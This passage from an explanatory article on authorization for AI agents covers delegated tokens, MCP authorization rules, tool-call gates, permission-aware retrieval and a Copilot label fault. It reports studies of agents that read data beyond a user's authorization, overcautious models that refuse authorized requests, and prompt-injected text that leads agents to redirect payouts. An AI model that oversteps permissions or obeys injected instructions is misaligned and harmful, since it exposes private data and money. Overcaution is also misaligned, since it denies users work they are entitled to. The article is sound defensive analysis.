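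These models are old, and current ones would surely do better. But Klisura and colleagues determined the correct answers for scoring with an ordinary program that compared each query with the role's permissions, and an operator could run such a program instead of asking the model. The more recent *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) addresses the same two errors: queries that violate the permissions and refusals of questions that the user's permitted data could answer.

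Agents also often read data they don't need when a task involves no rule about the user's permissions. In PrivacyPeek, every task could be completed without retrieving unneeded personal data, yet agents retrieved it in 7% to 52% of cases. Models that completed more tasks generally read more of this data, but GPT-5.1 completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and read unneeded data less than half as often. Zhang and colleagues found that defenses in the prompt prevented only a small part of this unnecessary reading. DeputyBench's checklist prevented almost all the premature reads, perhaps because it named the exact conditions for each task.

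Agents also go beyond what their own users have asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks and found this in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, a user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file. Setting the models to reason for longer barely changed the overall rate (19.1%, compared with 19.3%).

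Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may help, or the agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. Asking the user suits this problem better than the one in DeputyBench, because users can clarify what they meant, but an employee who lacks permission to see a record can't grant it. The agent would have to ask the record's owner.

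Tests that don't focus on permissions show a similar pattern. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with versions it should decline or query, for instance because the instructions conflict. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight and only then noticed that they could not rebook it, which is the same mistake as in the invoice example but with a more harmful first step. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) hides facts that bear on safety. Three of the ten models it tested were good at completing legitimate work but poor at stopping when they should.

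Outside help makes an agent follow company policy more reliably, much as the checklist did. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned written customer-service policies into step-by-step workflows and had a second model keep track of the steps. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. In telecom support, where the procedures are most rigid, it rose from 19% to 61%. Even with the workflows, more than a third of all tasks failed at least once in four attempts. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that a simpler checker that follows the conversation raised the same measure by 6 to 12 percentage points on airline tasks.

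*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of agents for sales and customer service, found a trade-off between confidentiality and useful work. With a standard prompt, models almost never refused requests for confidential information. When explicitly told to refuse such requests, they did so more often but completed fewer of their ordinary tasks.

### What operators can expect from a model's judgment

If the system that stores the bank details had refused to release them until someone verified the recipient, the hasty agent's request would have failed. Zhao and Lin's results suggest roughly how much this kind of enforcement would help. When they ignored violations that consisted only of reads, Neon's score rose from 59.3% to 92.7%, but Astra's only from 59.8% to 64.8%. Blocking the reads should have a similar effect if being blocked doesn't change what the agent does next. In SudoBench, a perfect block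 on unauthorized calls raised the share of pairs passed from 49% to 63%.

Permission checks prevent unauthorized access, but they can't make an overly cautious model do work it has refused. An operator with reliable checks can choose the model that completes more work. Without them, the operator has to rely on a cautious model, which will refuse authorized requests from employees and still make some unauthorized reads.

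The model's judgment is most useful where the company has no rule that a program can check. Some DeputyBench tasks depend on whether a newer policy overrides an older instruction, or whether a relative has authority over a customer's account. A model that detects the problem can stop and pass the request to a person. Zhao and Lin recommend human approval for cases that the evidence leaves unresolved. This adds protection, but it cannot replace a permission check in the system that holds the data.

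Operators can use the paired method to test their own assistants by sending each request twice, once from someone entitled to the result and once from someone who is not. The tester should read the log of tool calls as well as the replies. In the invoice example, the careful and hasty agents' replies would look the same, and the tester would see only from the log that one of them had opened the bank details.

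## Checking each action against the user's own permissions

Suppose a company's customer database lets sales employees see only customers in their own region. An employee who covers the north asks the company's AI assistant for the contract terms of a customer in the south. Whether the employee gets the terms depends mainly on whose credential the assistant presents to the database.

### One request under two designs

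Under either design, the employee signs in, the application sends the question to the model, and the model replies with a tool call for the southern customer's record. A more cautious model might have declined, but we assume this one didn't, perhaps because the employee gave a plausible reason.

With a shared service account, the application runs the lookup under the assistant's own identity, which can read records from every region because the assistant serves sales staff everywhere. The database checks the assistant's permissions and returns the record, and the model includes the contract terms in its answer. The database logs a permitted read by the assistant, so an administrator who later searches the log for employees reading outside their region will not find this read.

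With delegated access, the application presents a credential that represents the employee. The database finds that this employee may read only northern records, and returns an error. If R is again the set of permitted pairs, the database returns the record

with a service account, if (assistant, record) ∈ R

with delegated access, if (employee, record) ∈ R.

The model's judgment appears in neither condition, and the employee appears only in the one for delegated access.

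An operator can also keep the service account and have the application check whether the employee may see the record before it runs the lookup. This per-call authorization allows and denies the same lookups as delegated access, provided the application takes the employee's identity from the login session. If the model supplies the identity when it calls the tool, an employee can ask it to use a colleague's. Every function that uses the service account also needs the check, and omitting it from one function exposes the records of every region. Under delegated access, the database still checks permissions if a programmer forgets to add a check.

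Delegated access can only enforce the permissions set in R. An old database that gives every employee the same access will return the southern record under either design, and documents that someone has shared too widely will be exposed in the same way. Some work, such as a nightly report, runs without a user. It needs a service account, and the operator has to limit what that account can read.

### What a delegated token permits

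To act for the employee, the application attaches a token to each request, a piece of data that serves as proof of what the employee has allowed. It doesn't need the employee's password. Many AI applications obtain and use tokens under the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In MCP, the program in front of the customer database is called a server. The authorization rules build on OAuth, the standard behind the screen where a person lets one app use their account in another.

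In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) traces how an assistant that starts with no access gets a document from a company's file store under these rules. The sales assistant would go through the same steps. It first contacts the database's server without a token. The server rejects the request and directs the assistant to the authorization server, which issues tokens and may belong to someone else. The employee signs in there and approves the access. The assistant then receives a token and attaches it to every later request, and the database's server validates it each time.

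The Model Context Protocol's current rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026) and dated July 28, limit each token to one server. The assistant must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Otherwise, a malicious server could use the token an assistant had sent it to access the customer database.

Scopes limit the kinds of action a token allows, such as reading files but not changing them. If the assistant tries to change a record with a read-only token, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The assistant can then request a broader token, usually with the user's approval, which the rules call step-up authorization. If S is the set of actions in the token's scopes, the server should carry out action a on record r for user u only when

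a ∈ S and (u, r) ∈ R.

An operator can easily assume that checking half of this condition is enough. A scope for reading customer records doesn't limit access by region, so a server that checks only the scope will return the southern record even though the token is genuine and belongs to the employee.

Tokens also expire, and a server must reject an expired one. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short lifetimes so that a stolen token soon stops working. An assistant on a long task may therefore hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another login. For desktop programs and others that can't keep a secret, the authorization server must replace the refresh token after each use. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) expects refresh tokens and step-up authorization to matter more for agents, because an agent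 may keep working long after the user's last involvement.

Revocation means withdrawing access before it expires, and often takes longer than people expect. The authorization server can stop issuing new tokens at once, but a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept an old token until it expires. Looking up R on every request reduces this delay. If the employee moves from the northern team to the southern one at noon, the database can apply the new region at 12:01, even with a token issued that morning. This doesn't remove data the assistant has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain after the user loses access to its source.

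Revocation is harder still when each employee has separately approved each connection, because nobody has a complete list. MCP's maintainers addressed this with an extension, which Carleton (2026) declared stable on June 18 in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, a company's security team sets access policies in one place, using the identity provider that already handles its logins. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how the extension can base access on roles and groups, so when an employee transfers or resigns, what their assistant can reach changes too. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting the extension. It controls which servers an employee's assistant may use, but the customer database still has to separate north from south.

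If the program in front of the customer database calls a separate billing service, it must not forward the employee's token. It needs a second token issued for the billing service. This rule keeps tokens from working where they weren't meant to, but it doesn't specify whose permissions the second token should carry. A server could accept a properly delegated token, then call the billing service with its own all-powerful account. This would comply with the rule but recreate the confused deputy problem in the second call.

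Dissanayaka calls the July revision a "decisive security-hardening pass", while Tabata finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts in it. Tabata's description seems more accurate. The main new requirement is that an assistant check which authorization server sent a response, whenever the response includes that information. The requirement to validate a token's intended server dates from June 2025.

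### How many servers check anything

Authorization is optional in MCP, so the protocol's authorization rules apply only to implementations that support it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines for internet-connected devices to find 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. A fixed key usually has the same weakness as a service account, because anyone who holds the key gets all the access it allows.

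Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use and left out authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The distinction between service accounts and delegated access did not matter there because the server did not identify its callers.

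A server can use OAuth but implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. But they could test only servers that let unknown applications register automatically, and flaws in that feature affected 96.6% of the sample. They also had to exclude 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected.

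*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers (about 92%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' sample. The difference may come from how each study selected its servers. Both studied servers on the open internet, so neither figure describes servers that companies keep inside their own networks.

### Choosing the tools and authorizing the calls

Many operators try to limit what an assistant can do by limiting its tools. This offers real protection, since an assistant without a refund tool can't issue refunds. But if the assistant has the tool, somebody still has to decide whether each refund is allowed, given the amount and the account.

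In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined whether common software for building agents makes that second decision. The audit covered two code libraries for agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. For each, Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public code and traced what happens after the model produces a tool call.

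LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none has a fixed rule that compares the values in a call with a policy and blocks the call if they don't match. LangChain/LangGraph looks up the tool by name, generally checks that the values have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets the operator restrict the kinds of action and the key's powers, but within those limits it forwards the amounts, customers and other payment details that the model supplies.

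Developers can add such a check, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as a design choice rather than a vulnerability in any of the products. The library's makers could not realistically write the policy because they don't know which bank accounts a merchant owns, but they could have made the software refuse a payment when no policy exists. The audit did not cover any checks Stripe's own servers may perform.

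With delegated access, the default would do little harm in the sales example. LangChain would pass on the call for the southern record, but the database would refuse it. The default is much more dangerous when the tool uses a service account, or when the user's own permissions allow the harmful action.

Mellafe Zuvic's main example has such a user. A merchant's payment assistant can change the bank account that receives the merchant's earnings. The merchant is entitled to do this, so a check of the merchant's permissions would pass. But the assistant also reads text from outsiders, and that text can lead the model to propose an outsider's account. ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to stop this, sits between the model and the tools and applies five checks without using a language model:

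1. The tool must be on the operator's list. The payout tool is on it, so the call continues.
2. Every restricted value must be on the operator's list for that value. The list of payout accounts contains only the merchant's verified account, so ScopeGate denies the call at this point.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, a call that changes something must come with a trusted key identifying the operation, which limits repeated execution of the same request.
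5. ScopeGate denies everything that has not passed all the other checks, including any call that causes an error.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default path changed the account to an outsider's. ScopeGate denied the same call, and nothing changed.

The second check, the kind that Meta's account-recovery tool lacked, works only if its list comes from a source the model can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires the operator to supply the list and keep it fixed during a conversation. A merchant who opens a new bank account must get it added to the list some other way before the assistant can use it. That seems a reasonable requirement for payout accounts, but it would be impractical for a search tool, where the values differ with every question.

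### What ScopeGate's zeros are worth

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, which included altered spellings, wrong types of data and odd amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model try for 40 rounds, giving it ScopeGate's reasons after each denial. Of the model's 40 calls, 29 were unauthorized and all of those failed, nine were malformed, and two were legitimate. ScopeGate also did not deny any of ten legitimate calls.

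The results against attacks are less surprising than they may look. A program that compares an account number with a list of one will reject every other number unless the code has a bug. The tests were mostly a search for bugs, and they found one. An earlier version rejected amounts above the ceiling, but a special value that computers use for "not a number" is neither above nor below anything, so it passed. The current version requires

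a is finite and 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling,

which this value fails. One person wrote both the program and the tests, so an outside team might well find other bugs.

Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely denies such calls. If it wrongly denied a quarter of them, ten independent calls would still all pass about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). An incomplete list is the more practical worry for an operator, and tests with a correct list can't measure how often lists would be incomplete.

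To show why such a check is needed, Mellafe Zuvic also reports tests of 27 models using text in which an outsider requests a forbidden action. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model attempts the unauthorized call or reveals a planted marker, even if something would have blocked it. The rate averaged 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

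Companies often choose cheaper models for routine, high-volume work, so the gap matters if it is real. The sweep has no confidence intervals for the two averages, and Mellafe Zuvic chose how to classify the models by price. Several of the models are also well behind current ones. In separate comparisons, some models were far more likely to attempt the forbidden action when it was presented as a necessary part of the user's task, with Mistral Large's rate rising from 2.7% to 45.9%. These scenarios came from a single author too, and each had only one turn.

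A fixed list can't show whether a request for a new account came from the merchant or from an email. *ToolFence* (2026) tries to make this distinction by labeling each value in a tool call according to whether it appeared word for word in the user's request, came from another tool's output, or originated with the model. A second language model uses the labels in judging the call. An account number from an email would then look suspicious, while one that the merchant typed would count in the call's favor. This could reduce the number of lists the operator needs, but the second model can make mistakes. The labels also offer little protection against the northern sales employee, because that employee typed the southern customer's name.

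Where a permission check runs affects what information it can use and which requests it covers. A check close to the model can use the task and the conversation, but other code may reach the database without passing through it. A check in the database covers every request but often can use only a credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. If an operator can implement only one, the database is usually the better place, because no record can leave without passing the check there.

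### Permissions for parts of an application

Delegated access lets the assistant do everything the user may do, which is often far more than a task requires. Someone who wants help adding a meeting to a calendar doesn't necessarily want the assistant to read or delete every other appointment. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system for granting narrower permissions.

Each permission in AC4A combines a resource with an action. Resources form a tree. A calendar, for example, contains years, which contain months, which contain days. A user can grant permission to read the calendar for October 15, 2026, or to create events in January of any year. The application's developers specify which permissions each operation requires. For instance, deleting an entry requires write permission for that entry's date.

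When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which resources the call needs for each action and subtracts the ones the user has granted. If anything remains, it blocks the call. Suppose the agent requests the events of October 14 and 15 with permission to read only the 15th. Then

{14, 15} − {15} = {14},

which is not empty, so the agent gets nothing. The sales database could use a tree of regions and customers in the same way, with the northern employee's assistant limited to the three accounts it needs for a presentation. Sharma and Grossman also apply the system to agents that work through a web browser, where an agent would otherwise see everything on the page.

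AC4A enforces permissions, but it relies on users or administrators to grant the right ones and on developers to describe each operation correctly. Even then, an agent can infer information it isn't permitted to read. For example, an agent allowed to read only this week's calendar can see that a meeting repeats weekly, and so learn that it is scheduled for next week.

### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

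An agent whose token has the right scope and narrow permissions can still make mistakes after an action is approved. A person might approve taking a test server out of service, and the agent might then use that approval on a production server. Two parts of an agent might use the same approval at once. If the confirmation of a change never reaches the agent, it might make the change again.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses all of these by giving the agent no credentials for the systems it changes. The agent submits a proposal with the exact action, target and values. A separate component checks the proposal against the company's policy and, if it approves, issues a signed permission for that action alone. The agent sends this permission to a gateway that holds the real credentials. The gateway checks that the request matches the permission in every detail, marks the permission as used,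 and only then carries out the change. An ordinary token, by contrast, works for any number of calls within its scopes until it expires.

If the gateway gets no confirmation, it records the outcome as unknown and keeps the permission marked as used. This avoids a duplicate change, but someone may have to check separately whether the change happened. The gateway also can't start new actions while the shared record of permissions is unavailable.

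To test the single-use rule, He and Yu had many processes claim the same permissions at once. Of 6,560 claims on 82 permissions, 82 succeeded, one per permission. When 32 identical requests reached the gateway together, only one change took place. The gateway also rejected requests whose target or values differed from the approved ones.

The tests ran on one computer, with a simulated target system and simulated logins, and used a script instead of a language model as the compromised agent. They support the logic of the design but don't show how it would perform in a company with hundreds of systems. The design also fails if the agent can find another way in, such as an old password in a configuration file, and He and Yu leave it to the operator to close every such route.

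### When one agent hands work to another

All these checks depend on knowing whose authority a request carries, which is harder to determine when several agents share a task. Surapani and colleagues trace how this information gets lost in a chain that begins with a harmless request.

A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads an email in which an outsider requests a payment. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the task was read-only. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment. The payment service can confirm that the request came from the finance agent, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted it or that the user had asked only for a summary.

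Each system in the chain authenticated its caller correctly. The read-only limit existed only in the first agent's instructions, and that agent left it out when it described the job to the next one. If the finance agent had acted with the user's permissions, the payment service would have refused any user who wasn't allowed to make payments. But a user who works in accounts payable probably is allowed to, and in that case only the missing read-only limit could have stopped the payment.

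The remedy is to put the limit in the credential rather than in the description of the job. If S₀ is what the user delegated, S₁ what the first agent may do, and S₂ what the finance agent may do on its behalf, then the system should guarantee that

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

Some tokens can enforce this. Anyone holding a type of token called a macaroon can add restrictions before passing it on, but can't remove any. The first agent would hold a token that allows only reading invoices, so it could give the finance agent no more than that access. The payment service would then reject the payment, provided it can interpret the restrictions. Surapani and colleagues caution that the case for this approach is based on a small number of early proposals.

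Narrow tokens also offer little protection if the finance agent has its own service account. An agent given a read-only token could still use that account to make the payment. The operator would have to ensure that the agent can make payments only with authority it has received for the current task.

Revoking access is also harder when one agent hands work to another. Zhou and Zhang point out that the second agent may continue after the first has changed its plan. Two users may also have independently given the same agent access, and withdrawing one user's grant should not cancel the other's. VERA, a system in their survey, keeps an agent's access as long as at least one valid chain of grants remains.

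An operator can impose a single format for tokens and limits within one company, but not between companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can arise between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". If the finance agent belonged to a supplier, for example, the user's company could send it a restricted token, but the supplier would decide whether to honor it.

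### Permitted actions that are still wrong

The northern sales employee asks the assistant to give a customer a 10% discount, but the model picks another northern customer with a similar name. The employee is allowed to edit both records, so the pair (employee, record) is in R. The token is also valid and its scope covers the change. Every permission check therefore passes, and the wrong customer gets the discount.

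Sharma and Grossman give an example in which a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes other events to make room. AC4A would block the deletions if the user had granted only permission to read, but would allow them if the user had also permitted changes. The tests of KedgeFlow by He and Yu included a similar case. Given an overly permissive policy, KedgeFlow issued a valid permission for a harmful change and carried out the change once, exactly as specified.

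Several permitted actions can also together produce a result nobody approved. An assistant may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email without being allowed to email that file. Surapani and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which an agent combines customer records, support tickets and messages and works out a commercial secret that none of them contains. Checking one call at a time can't detect either case. Detecting them requires tracking where data came from and where it is going, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

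Operators often turn to human approval for these cases. Step-up authorization may already require a person to agree to broader access, but it doesn't establish whether the agent needs that access. Dissanayaka makes a similar point about OAuth, which can confirm that a grant is valid but not that the agent should have sought it. Surapani and colleagues propose reserving approval for serious actions such as payments, deletions and messages outside the company, and relying on narrow tokens and logging for routine reads. They would also show the reviewer the exact values and the sources that influenced the request. A merchant who sees the new payout account next to the email it came from has a fair chance of noticing the fraud, but will probably click yes if the prompt says only "Allow this action?" and is the thirtieth that day.

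## Keeping search and retrieval within the user's permissions

The northern sales employee asked about one named customer, so the database had only one record to check. Most questions to an office assistant don't name a record. When an employee asks how much the company pays for hotel rooms, the assistant has to search everybody's documents for the answer without using any that the employee isn't allowed to read.

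### From index to answer

Searching before calling the model, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, is known as retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits every document into passages in advance and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. The passages and their numbers form the index. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input. The model then uses them to write its answer.

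The ranking measures relevance and takes no account of permission. If several departments share an index, the best match for a question may be another department's confidential file. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested shared indexes with no permission filter, and the search returned another group's data in 98% to 100% of their attempts. If R is the set of permitted pairs, as before, a search by user u for question q should return only those documents d for which

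relevance(q, d) > θ and (u, d) ∈ R,

where θ is the lowest relevance worth returning.

An operator can enforce permissions at several points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate indexes for separate groups as strong protection for the most sensitive material. They are expensive, because a document shared by several groups needs a copy in each index. The more common choice is a single index with a permission filter inside the search. Microsoft does this for Copilot, with one organization-wide index of the files in SharePoint, its document-sharing system. With a single index, every passage must carry its document's permissions, so changing the permissions on a long document means updating all its passages.

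The operator can also let the search return everything, then remove the passages the user may not read before sending the rest to the model. This filter is the easiest to build but the weakest, because the index has already returned the restricted passages and no other check keeps them from the model.

Filtering the finished answer is worse still, because the model has already read the protected text and the filter has to recognize it in any wording. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), a small model told what each role may learn had a leakage rate of 46.52%. Having the same model filter its own answers reduced the rate only to 33.81%, while using the stronger GPT-5.1 as the filter reduced it to 10.42%. Filtering is therefore useful as a second line of defense but a poor substitute for withholding the text from the model.

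### Filtering before and after ranking

Suppose a company's index holds 100,000 passages, an employee is allowed to read 2,000 of them, and the assistant gives the model the ten best matches. If the permission filter runs before the search, the search ranks only those 2,000 passages and returns the best ten. If the filter runs afterwards, the search picks the ten best passages from the whole index, and the filter then removes any the employee isn't allowed to read.

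If permission is unrelated to relevance, each of those ten passages has a 2% chance of being readable by the employee. The expected number left is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the chance that none are left is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. The assistant would find nothing about four times out of five, even though the employee may have access to good documents on the subject. It would have to fetch about 500 passages to end up with ten, on average.

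People mostly ask about their own work, so they can usually read a larger share of the best matches than of the whole index. The table shows how much this matters.

| Share of best matches the employee may read | Expected passages left out of 10 | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |

Filtering first gives ten passages in every row, provided that the employee may read at least ten.

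Arceo and Narsing describe the same effect in large shared indexes. Filtering after the search still keeps other groups' data from the user, but the search misses more relevant passages as the index grows because other groups' documents take up the top results. They therefore recommend databases that can filter during the search.

Filtering first slows the search. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* reports that, in tests on an index of a million documents, filtering first was about 30% slower when the filter kept more than 30% of the documents and about seven times slower when it kept less than 2%. Microsoft still makes it the default because it guarantees the requested number of results if that many exist.

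The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) finds a sharp divide between filters that check a user against a permission list and filters that judge a request by its meaning. One filter that looked for confidential subjects caught only 74.35% of them when users left out the project's name. A rule inside the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so it is weak evidence for the rule. A better reason to trust the rule is that rephrasing a question does not change the user's permissions. The rule still depends on correct permission data, and the survey describes defenses that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong.

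### Permissions that change after indexing

A search filter usually checks a copy of the permissions that a program made when it last read the documents. Suppose the program runs every day at 2 a.m. and an employee leaves a merger project at 9 a.m. The file store blocks the employee immediately, but the assistant can keep quoting the merger files to them for another 17 hours, until the program runs again.

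Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reduces this delay with a second check. As AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* explains, its document search for AI applications first filters by the copied permissions and then asks the original system, such as SharePoint or Google Drive, whether the user still has access to each result. The user receives document d only if

(u, d) ∈ R_copied and (u, d) ∈ R_current.

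The employee who left the project fails the second test at once. A colleague who joined at 9 a.m. fails the first test until the permissions are next copied. The live check therefore corrects for withdrawn access but not for new access, which is safer than the reverse. Some delay remains, because AWS's *ACL-aware retrieval on managed knowledge bases* warns that the service may keep using stored login credentials for up to an hour. The service also doesn't replace the results it removes. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (April 2026) announced the same two checks for its office assistant.

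AWS calls the filtering in its document search "not a security boundary" because the search accepts whatever email address the application supplies, without verifying it. If a new hire is given a former employee's address, they also get that employee's access to documents unless the operator notices the reuse first.

When a query doesn't include the user's identity, AWS returns nothing from sources with permission lists. Early previews of Azure AI Search could return every document in that case, but Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

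Permissions must also apply to answers the assistant saves for reuse. If an executive asks about planned layoffs and the assistant saves its answer, an intern who asks the same question might get that answer without any search. To prevent this, the assistant can store the list of source documents with each answer and reuse the answer only for someone who may read all of them. *FinCacheServe* (2026) keeps such a list for a different reason, to delete every answer that depends on a document when the document changes. An operator could trigger the same deletion when a document's permissions change.

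Another approach is to search again and reuse a stored answer only if the new results contain its words. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on documents that had changed. Without the check, 51.5% of queries received unsafe stored answers, compared with 1.5% with it. The rate fell mostly because the system rarely reused answers. It answered 2% of queries from the store, compared with 56.5% without the check. The test concerned outdated content, but if the new search runs with the current user's permissions, the check should also reject most answers drawn from files that the user can't open.

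Some assistants also remember facts from earlier conversations. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, and none reliably prevented the old one from being retrieved. Two systems, one by default and the other after a change of settings, returned both policies and ranked the old one higher. Agents using these two systems then took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. The study used "revoked" to mean out of date and did not test withdrawn access. But a system would have the same weakness if it marked a memory as closed to a user and its search ignored the mark.

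### Oversharing

Copilot returns only what the user already has permission to view, but that includes anything someone has shared too widely. According to Microsoft's 2024 guidance, this happens because employees upload files without checking who can open the folder and prefer sharing with a large group to naming individuals. One such group, "Everyone except external users", includes the whole staff.

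Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* attributes oversharing to existing file permissions rather than to Copilot. In its example, a finance analyst has always had access to a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it. When the analyst asks for a summary of pay trends, Copilot includes the bonuses without bypassing any access controls.

Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, emphasizes that Copilot gathers material from everything a user can open, including files the user did not know about. A person searching a SharePoint library, by contrast, finds what they were looking for.

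The two views agree on the facts, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why both are right. Suppose 2,000 employees can open a salary file by mistake, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a year of ordinary browsing. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If an assistant raises each employee's chance to 1 in 500, the result is

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

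The permissions have not changed, but exposure has gone from unlikely to almost certain. Correcting the permissions reduces both probabilities to zero, which no setting in the assistant does. Petri's diagnosis is therefore the better guide to a lasting fix, but Copilot still adds risk because, as Petri itself says, it removes the protection of obscurity.

It is hard to say how common oversharing is. Petri quotes a 2025 figure from Concentric AI, a data-security vendor, that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organization is overshared. Concentric AI profits from a high number, and whether a file is overshared depends on what its owner wanted, which software can only infer. Orchestry, which reports that only 13% of administrators could accurately describe how one default sharing setting works, is also a vendor.

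Correcting years of accumulated permissions takes time, so Microsoft also offers ways to limit the damage in the meantime. Restricted Access Control closes a site to everyone outside a chosen group. Restricted Content Discovery leaves the permissions unchanged but keeps a site out of Copilot's searches. However, according to Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, Copilot can still find a file on such a site if the user has recently worked with it, and can still use one that is open in an Office program.

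### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot fault of early 2026

Some material should stay out of an assistant even when the user is allowed to read it. A company can attach a sensitivity label, such as Confidential, to a file or email and set a data-loss-prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. The email control was fairly new in early 2026. itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), which reposts a Microsoft notice, dates its release to June through September 2025.

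On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing confidential emails despite such a policy. Microsoft issued a service alert (CW1226324) on February 3. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected.

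Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to alerts seen by The Stack, but on February 19 the fix had still not reached all customers. The alert described the fault as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and attracted little notice until a news report two weeks later. TechInformed pointed out that public copies of the alert did not include the number of organizations or emails affected.

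Microsoft told The Stack that the fault involved emails that users had written themselves and that were in their own Drafts and Sent Items folders. It "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see," the company said. England's National Health Service, whose staff had received the alert, said the emails remained visible only to their creators and no patient information had been exposed, UNB reported.

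This is plausible, because permissions and labels are separate checks, and only the label check is known to have failed. Microsoft's further claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept. The policies were still in place, but Copilot was doing what they prohibited. A company may have good reason to exclude even a user's own confidential mail from Copilot, since a summary can end up in a document for other people. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organizations.

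After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a labeled message about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The policy protected the content, but the reply still confirmed that the message existed.

A label policy also covers only the products and places that implement it. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) reports that, until an extension due by June 2026, Microsoft's policy did not stop Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint from processing labeled files on a user's own computer. Microsoft's paper on other AI tools reports that on May 18, 2026, the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all refused a SharePoint file that the user had no permission to open, but all three read a labeled file that Microsoft's policy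 blocked for Copilot. The paper promotes Copilot over these rivals and describes using a single prompt for each condition. Still, the result is unsurprising because the rule was written for Copilot, and an operator that relies on labels should test each tool separately.

### Conversations with more than one person

Delegated access limits the assistant to what its user may read, but other people often read what the assistant writes. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, propose checking the permissions of everyone involved. If P is the set of participants, the assistant may give the model document d only when

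(p, d) ∈ R for every p in P.

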